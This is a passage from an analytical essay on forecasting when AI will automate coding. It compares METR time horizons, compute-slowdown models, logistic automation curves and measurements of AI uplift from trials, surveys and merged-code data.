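*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses a relative standard of this kind, comparing AI models' success rates with those of METR's contractors. The resulting horizon has risen much more steeply than METR's 50% horizon, which supports the idea that a human-relative horizon is superexponential. However, the contractors are a weak comparison group because their pay scheme encouraged them to give up early on long tasks. The AI Futures Model instead starts from METR's fixed-standard trend, and applying the infinite-horizon argument to that trend assumes that the two kinds of horizon eventually behave alike.

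Lifland's preferred definition also differs from METR's in how it measures human completion time. He counts all the time a typical person for the job would take, assuming they always finish eventually, whereas METR counts only successful attempts. On AXRP, Filan gave an extreme example of the consequences. Suppose one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task, and does it in an hour. An AI that succeeds 30% of the time is far more reliable than people, but METR's method would put its 50% horizon below one hour. Lifland pointed out that failure rates on METR's actual tasks were nowhere near that high.

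The mix of tasks can matter more than any of these definitions. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* considers software tasks that need few new ideas and whose results a program can easily check. It predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will reach a 50% horizon of years to decades on these tasks, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. If that is right, an AI can have a horizon longer than a human career on one set of coding tasks and still be unable to replace a company's coders.

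### Other explanations for the recent acceleration

Horizons have doubled faster since 2024 than before, as expected if g is below 1. But in December 2025 Kokotajlo thought that a value of g below 1 was probably not the cause, because progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, where he had no theoretical reason to expect superexponential growth. He suggested that the cause was reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which an AI attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. AI companies began to scale it up rapidly in 2024.

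A company can scale up reinforcement learning many times over at little cost while it is a small part of training, but not once it uses most of the compute. A reader of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* quoted Toby Ord's October 2025 estimate that companies had already scaled it up about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another million-fold increase would cost about a million times as much. On this account, the fast doublings were temporary, and Kokotajlo expected growth to begin returning to its long-run average at about that time.

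The slowdown had not appeared by April. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), horizons for new models such as Opus 4.6 continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. These changes affect d but not g. Three or four months of data cannot distinguish a superexponential curve from a faster exponential one, or from a boost that companies have not yet exhausted. If the boost is temporary, a forecaster who bases d on the recent doubling time will underestimate how much progress all later doublings need.

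### The horizon requirement

The horizon requirement is the forecaster's estimate of how long AI's horizon on METR-style tasks must be before it can replace a company's whole coding staff. No test has measured this, and estimates differ enormously. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* gives two estimates for a superhuman coder, a stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. A superhuman coder matches a company whose coders are all as good as its best one, work 30 times as fast and are 30 times as numerous.

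| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 3.1 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 1.5 months | 6.3 |
| Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 10 years | 12.7 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | About 125 to 130 years | 16.3 |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Automated Coder | 3 years | 10.9 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | 1 year | 9.3 |

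Each forecaster is also very unsure of his own answer. In April 2025, Lifland's 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years, and his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic's ran from 16 hours to two work-years.

The 125-year figure is so high because it describes performance on benchmark tasks, which Lifland assumes are much easier for AI than real work of the same length. In April 2025, he thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six months on real work, timed on the best people with strong incentives. He raised this to ten years, about 20 times as long, for tasks like METR's, timed in METR's way.

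Familiarity with the code explains some of that gap. The maintainers of METR's code, who already knew it, solved problems 5 to 18 times faster than METR's contractors did. If the same ratio held for very long tasks, which nobody has tested, Lifland's 125 years would correspond to 7 to 25 years of an experienced employee's work, and Kokotajlo's one year to three to ten weeks. The rest of Lifland's requirement must come from other differences between benchmarks and jobs, such as vague goals, results that are hard to check and mistakes that are difficult to undo. One reader defended the high figure as an allowance for tacit knowledge, the know-how that experienced staff have never written down.

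Kwa called horizons of three years or 125 years "complete overkill" for automating enough coding to make experiments and research taste the new bottleneck. Kokotajlo agreed about the 125 years and said this was a large part of why his own requirement was lower. He seems to assume that an AI able to do a year-long coding task reliably would already have most of the skills needed for the remaining coding work. He lowered his requirement from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him, which is a judgement about how useful a system with a horizon of hours already seems. He has said that he does not know whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether 100 years would be necessary.

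The disagreement is partly about the milestone. Coding could stop being the main bottleneck while people still do a few difficult pieces of it, but the Automated Coder has to replace everyone, so a high requirement is easier to defend for that milestone. However, Lifland's figure rose more than tenfold between April and December 2025 even though the later milestone is the weaker of the two. His estimate is evidently too imprecise for another tenfold difference to mean much.

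Forecasters also cannot set the requirement independently of g. In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, one reader argued that the infinite-horizon argument concerns only how horizons respond to ability, not how much ability an Automated Coder needs. Suppose a forecaster believes, for other reasons, that it needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. Learning that horizons will shoot up after a 100-fold increase gives the forecaster no reason to expect the Automated Coder sooner. Instead, the horizon at the 1,000-fold level will be longer than the forecaster thought, so the requirement should rise.

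Lifland replied that a very long horizon would be direct evidence that an AI could automate coding. This is a fair answer if the forecaster has a firm view of the horizon needed to automate coding and no separate view of the effective compute. But the reader's objection holds for anyone who chose a requirement while picturing exponential growth and then lowered g. Kokotajlo recognised the same difficulty when he tried an exponential trend in place of his usual one. He doubted that he should keep his horizon requirement fixed, because a different trend implied a different interpretation of the horizon.

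### If compute growth slows

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives the horizon from progress with a simpler model. It concludes that horizons grow in proportion to compute, so halving the growth in compute would also halve the growth in the horizon.

Their first equation makes the horizon some function of effective compute, where C is training compute:

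H = F(S × C)

The second describes software research, with X for the compute that a company spends on experiments:

S′ = constant × S<sup>1−β</sup> × X<sup>λ</sup>

As in Kwa's model, β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The exponent λ measures how much research output rises with experiment compute. Human and AI labour do not appear.

Dividing the second equation by S gives the growth rate of software efficiency, which is proportional to X<sup>λ</sup>S<sup>−β</sup>. If software efficiency grows too fast for the supply of experiments, S<sup>−β</sup> falls faster than X<sup>λ</sup> rises and growth slows. If it grows too slowly, growth speeds up. It settles where the two effects cancel. Writing r for the growth rate of each quantity, this happens when

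r<sub>S</sub> = (λ/β) × r<sub>X</sub>

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the adjustment takes only months while compute is growing quickly, so they ignore the delay.

The growth rate of the horizon is γ(r<sub>C</sub> + r<sub>S</sub>), where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, they grow at the same rate, r<sub>R</sub>. Substituting for r<sub>S</sub> then gives

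r<sub>H</sub> = γ × (1 + λ/β) × r<sub>R</sub>

Between 2019 and 2025, both the horizon and research compute grew at roughly constant rates. Since λ and β are constants, γ must have been constant too, which makes F a power law. If F stays a power law, the horizon will keep growing in proportion to compute. This is the g = 1 case of the AI Futures Model, with d = ln 2/γ.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models used nearly the same training methods but very different amounts of compute. The horizons were mostly converted from scores on other benchmarks. With a separate starting level for each family and benchmark, one slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Llama models of every size had trained on the same data, so the balance between size and data varied within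 the family. To adjust for this, they replaced each model's compute with the least that could have reached the same prediction error in training, which raised the figure to 95%. They estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the effective compute.

This is some of the most direct evidence on how horizons depend on compute, and it doesn't support g below 1. The curves even flattened slightly at the top, meaning doublings got a little harder. But the test covered only two families of models, all much weaker than current AI, and Lifland's argument concerns horizons far beyond the range tested.

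To forecast the effect of a slowdown in compute growth, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. In this projection, compute grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028, then more slowly. They forecast that the 50% horizon will reach one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. The 80% horizon reaches it seven years later than the old trend predicts.

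The delay is longer at 80% because the 80% horizon is shorter, so more doublings remain before it reaches a given milestone when the slowdown begins. Suppose growth falls to a third of its old rate, so that a doubling that used to take 7 months takes 21. A milestone one doubling away when the slowdown starts then arrives 14 months late, and one six doublings away arrives seven years late.

The forecast depends on leaving labour out of the research equation. Even if AI could do unlimited research work, software would improve no faster than experiment compute allowed. This assumption rules out a software-only explosion, in which AI improves software ever faster without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues say so and limit their forecast to the period before any such explosion. Adding human researchers to the equation changes the result little. They estimate that, with staff growing 1.6-fold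 a year, halving the growth of compute would reduce growth in the horizon by about 45%, rather than 50%. AI labour could have a larger effect because it could grow much faster than a company's staff.

Assuming a constant γ can make the estimated delay too short or too long. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed γ to fall as compute grew, in line with the flattening in their data, the delay to a one-week 50% horizon rose from two years to seven. If γ instead rises, as it does when g is below 1, their main results overstate the delay. The last doublings before an Automated Coder would then need so little extra effective compute that they might come quickly even if growth were slow.

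Time horizons have also grown faster since publication than the paper assumed. A seven-month doubling time from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 gives about five hours by February 2026, when METR measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Even METR's lower estimate from the common slope, 8.4 hours, is well above the trend. Proportionality could explain this if growth in research compute had sped up by as much, but the shift to reinforcement learning could also have increased the progress from each unit of compute. If horizons keep growing faster than assumed until 2028, fewer doublings to a one-month horizon will remain when compute growth slows, and the delay in reaching it will be shorter than seven years.

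## Setting the midpoint and slope from evidence

A logistic curve has two parameters, so a forecaster needs two pieces of information to fix it. These can be two points on the curve. If AI can do a share f<sub>1</sub> of the work at effective compute E<sub>1</sub>, and f<sub>2</sub> at E<sub>2</sub>, then

v = ( logit(f<sub>2</sub>) − logit(f<sub>1</sub>) ) / ln(E<sub>2</sub> / E<sub>1</sub>)

ln E<sub>50</sub> = ln E<sub>1</sub> − logit(f<sub>1</sub>) / v

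One point and a slope determine a sigmoid just as well as two points do. The AI Futures Model originally used two points, while Kwa uses a point and a slope. Both methods need an estimate of how much AI helps today, and the evidence for that ranges from almost no gain to a fourfold gain.

### Two points, or a point and a slope

The AI Futures Model sets the lower point of the curve at the present. The forecaster estimates today's coding uplift, and the model calculates what share of coding must be automated to produce it. The upper point is 100% automation, at the effective compute required for an Automated Coder. The December 2025 version derived that compute level from the time horizon.

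Fixing both ends of the curve determines its slope. If AI does 40% of coding today and the ceiling is 105%, then 100% is about 3.5 slope units away, and the distance in ln E between those two points sets the slope. In the worked example for the doubling difficulty factor, g, an Automated Coder requires 1,200 times today's effective compute at g = 0.9 and 1.4 million times at g = 1.

| | g = 0.9 | g = 1 |
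|---|---|---|
| Effective compute of an Automated Coder | 1,200 times today's | 1.4 million times today's |
| 1/v | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Effective compute at the curve's midpoint | 2.7 times today's | 7.2 times today's |
| Share of coding after a 13-fold rise in E | 72% | 56% |

A more distant endpoint therefore also flattens the curve, which slows automation from the start. This makes the model's near-term forecast depend on guesses about the far future. A forecaster who changes his mind about tasks that take a century also changes his forecast of automation next year, from 72% to 56%. By Amdahl's law, this lowers the uplift from 3.6 to 2.3. If the logistic shape is right, the growth of uplift over the next year or two is also evidence about how far away the endpoint is.

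Kwa directly guesses the share of the work AI does today (25% to 50%) and the slope (1/v between 1.5 and 4.2). In his note for METR, he says his colleague David Rein would raise the lower bound of 1/v to 2.1. Kwa's ranges put the midpoint anywhere from today's effective compute to about 100 times as much. The level of effective compute at which AI does 99% of the work then follows from these guesses.

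### Kwa's estimate from two dates

In the discussion of his note, Kwa argued that recent uplift already rules out the flattest curves. He took a coding uplift of 1.6 at the start of 2026 from the AI Futures Model's website, which by Amdahl's law implies an automated share of 37.5%. He assumed that the share was at most 20% a year earlier. The logit of the share therefore rose from at most −1.39 to −0.51, an increase of at least about 0.88 in a year.

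Kwa equated that year with an 8-fold rise in the time horizon and a 45-fold rise in effective compute. Since ln 45 is 3.8, 1/v is 3.8/0.88, or about 4.3, a slightly gentler slope than any in his range. But in his model, effective compute grows 13-fold a year, and at that rate the same 0.88 logits give a 1/v of about 2.9, near the middle of the range.

The two values differ because the slope is measured per unit of ln E and the calculations use different figures for growth in E. Each value is consistent with its own growth figure, but mixing them distorts the forecast. A forecaster who took 4.3 from the first calculation and then ran the model at 13-fold growth would have automation rising by 0.59 logits a year, a third slower than the original estimate.

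Kwa then extended the line to 95%, which he treated as roughly equivalent to full coding automation in the AI Futures Model because that model has a 105% ceiling. He concluded that AI would reach 95% at a time horizon of 14 years, well short of Lifland's requirement of 125 years.

The arithmetic only roughly holds. Going from 37.5% to 95% takes 3.46 logits, or 3.9 times the gain made in 2025, so the horizon has to grow by 8<sup>3.9</sup>, about 3,700-fold. To reach 14 working years, it must start at 7.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was about five hours, which would grow to nine or ten years. Lifland's 125 years also refers to an 80% horizon, and Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes. From that starting point, the horizon would be about ten months when AI reached 95%, so the like-for-like conflict with Lifland's figure is larger than Kwa claimed.

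The result also depends heavily on the choice of 95%. Getting from 95% to 99% requires a horizon about 50 times longer, which would raise Kwa's 14 years to 700. His argument against a 125-year requirement therefore works only if the last few percent of coding are as easy as the ceiling implies.

Lifland first asked where the 1.6 came from, then said the correct value was 1.8 and that nobody had updated the website after a late change. The correction raises the share at the start of 2026 to 44% and the yearly gain to 1.16 logits. With everything else unchanged, the horizon at 95% falls from 14 years to about one. That strengthens Kwa's case, but an estimate that moves this far when one input changes by 0.2 is weak evidence.

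Lifland's main objection was that there is very little evidence about present uplift or its trend, or about whether a logistic share converted into uplift is a reasonable description. He doubted that uplift could give much tighter forecasts than the time horizon, though he accepted that better data might change this within a year or two. Kwa agreed that they needed better data, but replied that the AI Futures Model has the same problem, since it also assumes a logistic share that nobody can measure any better than uplift.

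The 1.6 was an estimate for coding, but Kwa's curve covers all AI research and development, which is another mismatch that neither of them pursued. If coding is half the work and AI does 37.5% of it but nothing else, AI does only about 19% of the total.

### From task lengths to an automation curve

Kwa's note also suggests estimating the slope from the spread of task lengths in a job. Suppose a share w<sub>i</sub> of a job's working hours goes into tasks of length t<sub>i</sub>. Averaging METR's success curve over these tasks gives the share of work that an AI with horizon h completes:

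f(h) = Σ w<sub>i</sub> σ( b ( log<sub>2</sub> h − log<sub>2</sub> t<sub>i</sub> ) )

For example, suppose 10% of the hours go into 15-minute tasks, 20% into one-hour tasks, 40% into four-hour tasks, 20% into 16-hour tasks and 10% into 64-hour tasks. Let b be 0.58, the slope METR found when it fitted a single slope to all AIs.

| 50% horizon | Success on 15-minute tasks | Success on 4-hour tasks | Success on 64-hour tasks | Share of all work |
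|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 76% | 24% | 3% | 29% |
| 4 hours | 91% | 50% | 9% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 97% | 76% | 24% | 71% |
| 64 hours | 99% | 91% | 50% | 86% |
| 256 hours | almost 100% | 97% | 76% | 94% |

The last column follows an S-curve in the logarithm of the horizon. Its midpoint is four hours, the median task length by working time. Near the middle it gains about 0.44 logits per doubling of the horizon, compared with 0.58 for tasks of a single length. The curve is flatter because it combines two spreads, the gradual fall in success as tasks get longer and the variety of task lengths. Their variances, measured in doublings, add. If success fell from 100% to zero at the horizon, as Tadepalli assumes, the slope would depend only on the variety of task lengths.

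Converting this slope into v requires knowing how much progress each doubling of the horizon takes. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that each doubling takes 4.6 times the effective compute, which makes 1/v about 3.5. If an 8-fold longer horizon takes 45 times the effective compute, as in Kwa's pairing, 1/v is 2.9. If it takes 13 times, 1/v is 1.9. All three values are inside Kwa's range, although the task lengths in this example are invented. A company could replace them with real ones from its records of how staff spend their time.

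The midpoint is harder to estimate. With a five-hour horizon, AI would already do 54% of the work in the example. But METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers suggests that a five-hour benchmark horizon might correspond to only half an hour in a real job, which would lower the share to 21%. Kwa suggests a correction factor of this kind, which, if constant, would move the midpoint without changing the slope.

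The formula also treats a task with a 50% chance of success as half automated, which overstates automation if people must find and repair the failures. Suppose a company gave AI only the tasks on which it succeeds 98% of the time. The 50% horizon would then have to reach about 400 hours, rather than four, before AI could do half the work in the example.

The slope may be much flatter outside METR's tasks. Mertens and colleagues found that success on their text-based job tasks improved by about 0.36 logits a year. If the automation share rose at the same rate in logits while effective compute grew 13-fold a year, 1/v would be about 7. That is far outside Kwa's range, though AI research is probably more like METR's software tasks than like the average job.

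### Controlled trials

A controlled trial is the most direct way to measure uplift. In METR's trials, experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The first trial, in early 2025, had 16 developers. The second, which began in August 2025, had 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The last column gives the uplift calculated from the change in task time with AI that METR (2026) reports.

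| Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

The early result can't be placed on an automation curve, because an uplift below 1 would mean that AI could do a negative share of the work. In the models, people don't use AI where it slows them down, but the developers believed that it had made them about 20% faster.

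METR considers the later figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers had become unwilling to work without AI, even for pay, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Participants who ran several AI agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task took.

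Reanalysing the data cannot recover the missing tasks, but it shows the direction of the bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer with the largest estimated gain was 25% faster. If people held back the tasks with the largest expected gains, the average over all their work was probably above 6%. Even 25% is well below what most people report about themselves, and is about the same as the 26% gain in software development that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives from published studies.

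### What workers report

Surveys give higher figures. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, how much AI had changed their work. The median reported speedup was 3×. METR asked about the value of the work in three ways and got medians between 1.4× and 2×.

AI can speed up people's tasks by more than it raises the value of their work, because it changes which tasks they do. For example, a researcher might spend an hour using AI to build an interactive display of her data that would have taken a week by hand. But she would never have built the display without AI, and it may add little to her project. The gain in value is the right input for the models because it is closer to what matters for research progress.

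Respondents estimated the value gain at 1.3× for March 2025 and 2× for March 2026, and they expected 2.5× by March 2027. There are good reasons to discount these levels. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and developers in its early-2025 trial had overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know that result well, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work for two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains.

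One wording asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, a team would need as a replacement. Another asked how long the respondent would have needed to deliver equally valuable work. The first measures parallel uplift and the second measures serial uplift, so METR expected larger answers to the first, but the answers were not clearly larger. People do not seem to distinguish between the two kinds of uplift when they answer.

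### Merged code at Anthropic

Records of finished work avoid the problem of self-assessment. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a METR note of July 2026, Kwa asks what this implies for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a simple Cobb–Douglas function gives

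serial uplift = 8<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 2.8

The result depends on the value of the extra code, and hardly at all on how well coding substitutes for other research work. If AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, Kwa's estimate falls from 2.8 to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines for the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a central value of 1.8 cuts the eightfold increase in code to 4.4-fold, and the uplift to about 2. However, a 1.3-fold speed-up of the non-coding work would raise the original estimate to 3.2.

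Kwa settles on an uplift of about 2.5. His colleague Nate Rush thinks he concludes too much from a single measure. Rush points out that if AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it has almost no value, the real increase in useful code is closer to 2.5-fold, and the same formula then gives an uplift of only 1.6. Kwa also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly between coding and other work, and he accepts that some may write more code because it has become fun.

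Kwa's figure is consistent with Anthropic's own statement that AI falls "well short" of doubling the company's pace of progress, because progress depends on compute as well as people. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speedup equals the serial labour uplift raised to the power 0.55. An uplift of 2.8 would speed up progress 1.8-fold, and doubling the pace would require an uplift of 3.5.

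Kwa's July estimate of 2.8 is harder to reconcile with his January guesses. The estimate is of serial uplift, which under the AI Futures Model's square-root rule is equivalent to having eight times as many researchers, or an automation share of 88%. His January ranges don't allow a share that high by mid-May. Even if 2.8 were parallel uplift, the share would be 65%, which his ranges allow only with the highest starting share, 50% at the start of the year, and the steepest slope. Either the January range was too low for Anthropic, or the merged code greatly overstates the gain.

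### Work no engineer could do in a day

Epoch AI used public records to study 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It asked three AI models how long each merged change would take an experienced engineer without AI, took the median estimate, and added up the estimated hours for each person per day. The method adapts one by Amy Deng at METR, who had estimated an upper limit on uplift from 5,305 transcripts of METR staff using Anthropic's Claude Code.

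| Quarter | Days of work by contributors | Worth at least 12 hours | Worth at least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

No one can do 24 hours of unaided work in a day, so the last column suggests that AI contributes a lot on some days. The first row is based on only two such days. The rise since late 2025 is much better supported, and it agrees with the growth in merged code at Anthropic over the same months.

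The study can't be used to estimate average uplift. On three quarters of the days in the latest period, the changes were worth less than 12 hours of work. For the typical change, the highest of the three AI estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, so the 24-hour threshold is very imprecise. Epoch AI treats the hours as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something simpler.

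### Shares that are not the automation share

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that this takes direct evidence from inside AI companies. Its best-known figure is the share of code that AI writes. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code almost certainly overstate the productivity gain.

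An automation share of 80% would free four fifths of the hours people used to spend coding. A high share of written code doesn't imply this, because much of the code is extra and people still have to specify and check it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review is now the bottleneck at Anthropic. The share of code Claude writes doesn't measure the time people spend on review, because reviewing code doesn't add to the amount people write.

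In September 2026, Anthropic also reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Work counts towards this index only once Claude does most of it, with people supervising. An AI that saves a researcher half her time on every task but leads none of the work would score zero on the index, although the automation share would be 50%. This is why the index could be below 1% in February, a month after Kwa put the automation share at 25% to 50%.

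The index also grows differently, rising 3.5 logits in six months, from 1% to 26%. If the index were an automation share, that rise would require a 1/v of about 0.4 at 13-fold growth, nearly four times as steep as Kwa's steepest curve. A measure with a high threshold can jump like this when many tasks cross the threshold at about the same time, even if the hours people save are rising steadily. Anthropic used its own AI models to make the ratings, which is another reason not to read the index as a measure of time saved.

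### Anchoring the AI Futures Model on uplift and revenue

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two alternatives to the time horizon. It now gives the most weight to coding uplift because, as Kwa argued in February, forecasters can estimate the uplift an Automated Coder would provide more confidently than the time horizon it would need.

A simple version assumes that the gain from AI, defined as uplift minus one, grows exponentially until it reaches the Automated Coder's level. It has three inputs, for which Kokotajlo's median values are a present coding uplift of 2×, a doubling time of 5 months for the gain, and an uplift of 20× for the Automated Coder. With these values, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Raising the Automated Coder's uplift to 32×, the median that the full model implies, adds less than four months. By comparison, moving the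 horizon requirement from one year to 125 years added 28 months in the earlier example with g = 1.

The uplift needed is open to dispute. A reader of the announcement objected that no multiple shows that AI could work without people, because if the last human contribution is essential, output without it is zero. By Amdahl's law, an uplift of 20× leaves people doing 5% of the work. With the 105% ceiling, the model in effect assumes that this objection is wrong, because full automation arrives at the point where a curve without the ceiling would give an uplift of 21×.

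In the full model, the forecaster sets the present uplift and the present doubling time of the gain. The model fits an automation curve to both and uses it to calculate the effective compute of an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project previously defined the curve by two points but now uses a point and a slope, as Kwa's model does, so the endpoint is calculated from the curve. The curve still has a ceiling, so the gain grows roughly exponentially at first and then faster as full automation approaches.

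For its revenue anchor, the AI Futures Project fits an exponential curve from the Epoch Capabilities Index to the yearly revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecaster then sets the endpoint by guessing what revenue such a company would have when it first gets an Automated Coder. This guess has the same weakness as the horizon requirement, since no company has ever been in that position. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company sets aside for customers. The AI Futures Project expects revenue growth to slow and uses 5× to 7× a year as its median, down from the 10× a year that Anthropic has sustained.

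All three anchors lead to similar dates, which Kokotajlo finds somewhat reassuring. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for each method and the methods share assumptions about compute and staff. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, except that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift values.

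### How steep is the curve?

Kokotajlo's doubling time can be compared with Kwa's slope only if both refer to the same kind of uplift. Kwa's identity, in which the gain is proportional to E<sup>v</sup>, holds for parallel uplift. The AI Futures Model's December figure of 1.8 was also parallel, meaning that AI was worth having 1.8 times as many software engineers. The August update is less clear. It describes coding uplift as a speed-up, which suggests serial uplift, but the full model calculates it from total coding labour, which is parallel.

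At 13-fold yearly growth in effective compute, the parallel gain has a doubling time of 3.2 months multiplied by 1/v, so Kwa's range implies doubling times of about 5 to 14 months. If Kokotajlo means parallel uplift, his 5 months is at the steep end of that range. If he means serial uplift, the parallel gain would now be doubling every 3.8 months, because a serial uplift of 2× is a parallel uplift of 4× under the square-root rule. This requires a 1/v of about 1.2, which is steeper than any value in Kwa's range.

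The table shows the results of applying the parallel reading to each pair of estimates. The gain equals the odds of the automation share, so when the gain grows by some factor, the share's logit rises by the natural log of that factor.

| Basis of the estimate | Change in uplift | Logits per year | 1/v at 13-fold growth in E | Doubling time of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's two dates | 1.25 to 1.6 in 12 months | 0.88 | 2.9 | 9.5 months |
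| The same, with Lifland's correction | 1.25 to 1.8 in 12 months | 1.2 | 2.2 | 7.2 months |
| Value gain in the survey by METR | 1.3 to 2 in 12 months | 1.2 | 2.1 | 6.9 months |
| Kokotajlo's median | – | 1.7 | 1.5 | 5 months |
| Merged code at Anthropic, using the square root | 1.6 to 2.8 in 6 months | 2.3 | 1.1 | 3.6 months |
| Surveys of Anthropic's staff | 1.25 to 4 in 7 months | 4.3 | 0.6 | 2 months |

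The two steepest estimates come from Anthropic over a few months in which it introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a larger advance than usual. The AI Futures Project corrects for this by lengthening the doubling time in the staff surveys from 2 months to about 3.5. The surveys also covered different groups. The earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users, and the later one is an average over a wider group. Kokotajlo argues that a tendency to exaggerate would not affect the trend unless it had grown. That is true if people overstate the gain by the same factor each time, but staff who have just received an impressive new model may well exaggerate more. He chose 5 months partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the doubling time was longer.

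The choice of months matters a lot in the merged-code data. Anthropic's merged code was 2.5 times its old baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. By Kwa's square-root formula, the gain doubled in under two and a half months between the first two of these quarters, but grew at a rate of one doubling every eight months between the last two.

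The comparison between Kokotajlo and Kwa also mixes coding with research as a whole, which could explain their different starting levels of uplift. Suppose coding uplift is 2× in the serial sense, so that AI does 75% of coding, and coding is half of research. If AI does nothing else, it does 37.5% of research, which is the midpoint of Kwa's range for January.

New data could narrow the range of slopes fairly soon. Starting from an uplift of 2× in August 2026, a 5-month doubling time gives about 3.6× by March 2027, while a 14-month doubling time gives 2.4×. Respondents to METR's survey predicted 2.5× for that month, and METR hopes to ask them the same questions again.

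## Which assumptions move the forecast dates

Dividing the logits still to gain by the logits gained each year gives a rough time to 99% automation in Kwa's model. Going from 37.5%, the middle of Kwa's range for January 2026, to 99% takes 5.1 logits. While effective compute (E) grows 13-fold a year, ln E rises by about 2.6 a year, and each logit requires ln E to rise by 1/v. At that pace, AI would reach 99% in 3.0 years on Kwa's steepest curve, 5.7 years in the middle of his range and 8.4 years on his gentlest curve.

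In his note for METR, however, Kwa assumes that this growth slows. Human labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then its yearly growth falls from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. Software progress also slows, because research output rises too slowly to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The last column below comes from stepping Kwa's equations forward in time, with the other parameters at the middle of their ranges and the fast growth of inputs ending at the start of 2029.

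| 1/v | Date of 99% automation at constant 13-fold growth | Date from Kwa's equations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Start of 2029 | Start of 2029 |
| 2.85 | Autumn 2031 | Early 2033 |
| 4.2 | Spring 2034 | Early 2038 |

The steepest curve reaches 99% before the slowdown begins, so its date doesn't change, but the slowdown delays the gentlest curve by nearly four years. In the middle case, effective compute is growing only about sixfold a year by 2031. An error in the slope therefore adds more calendar time if it pushes the last few logits into the 2030s.

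### What moves the date in Kwa's simulation

Kwa runs the model many times with random parameter values, each drawn independently from a triangular distribution, which makes values near the middle of a range more likely than values at its ends. He gives the median date of 99% automation as late 2032 in his summary, but as mid-2032 later in the same note. Most of the 40 runs he plots reach 99% by the early to mid-2030s. By 2035, research output in most runs is 300 to 3,000 times its present level.

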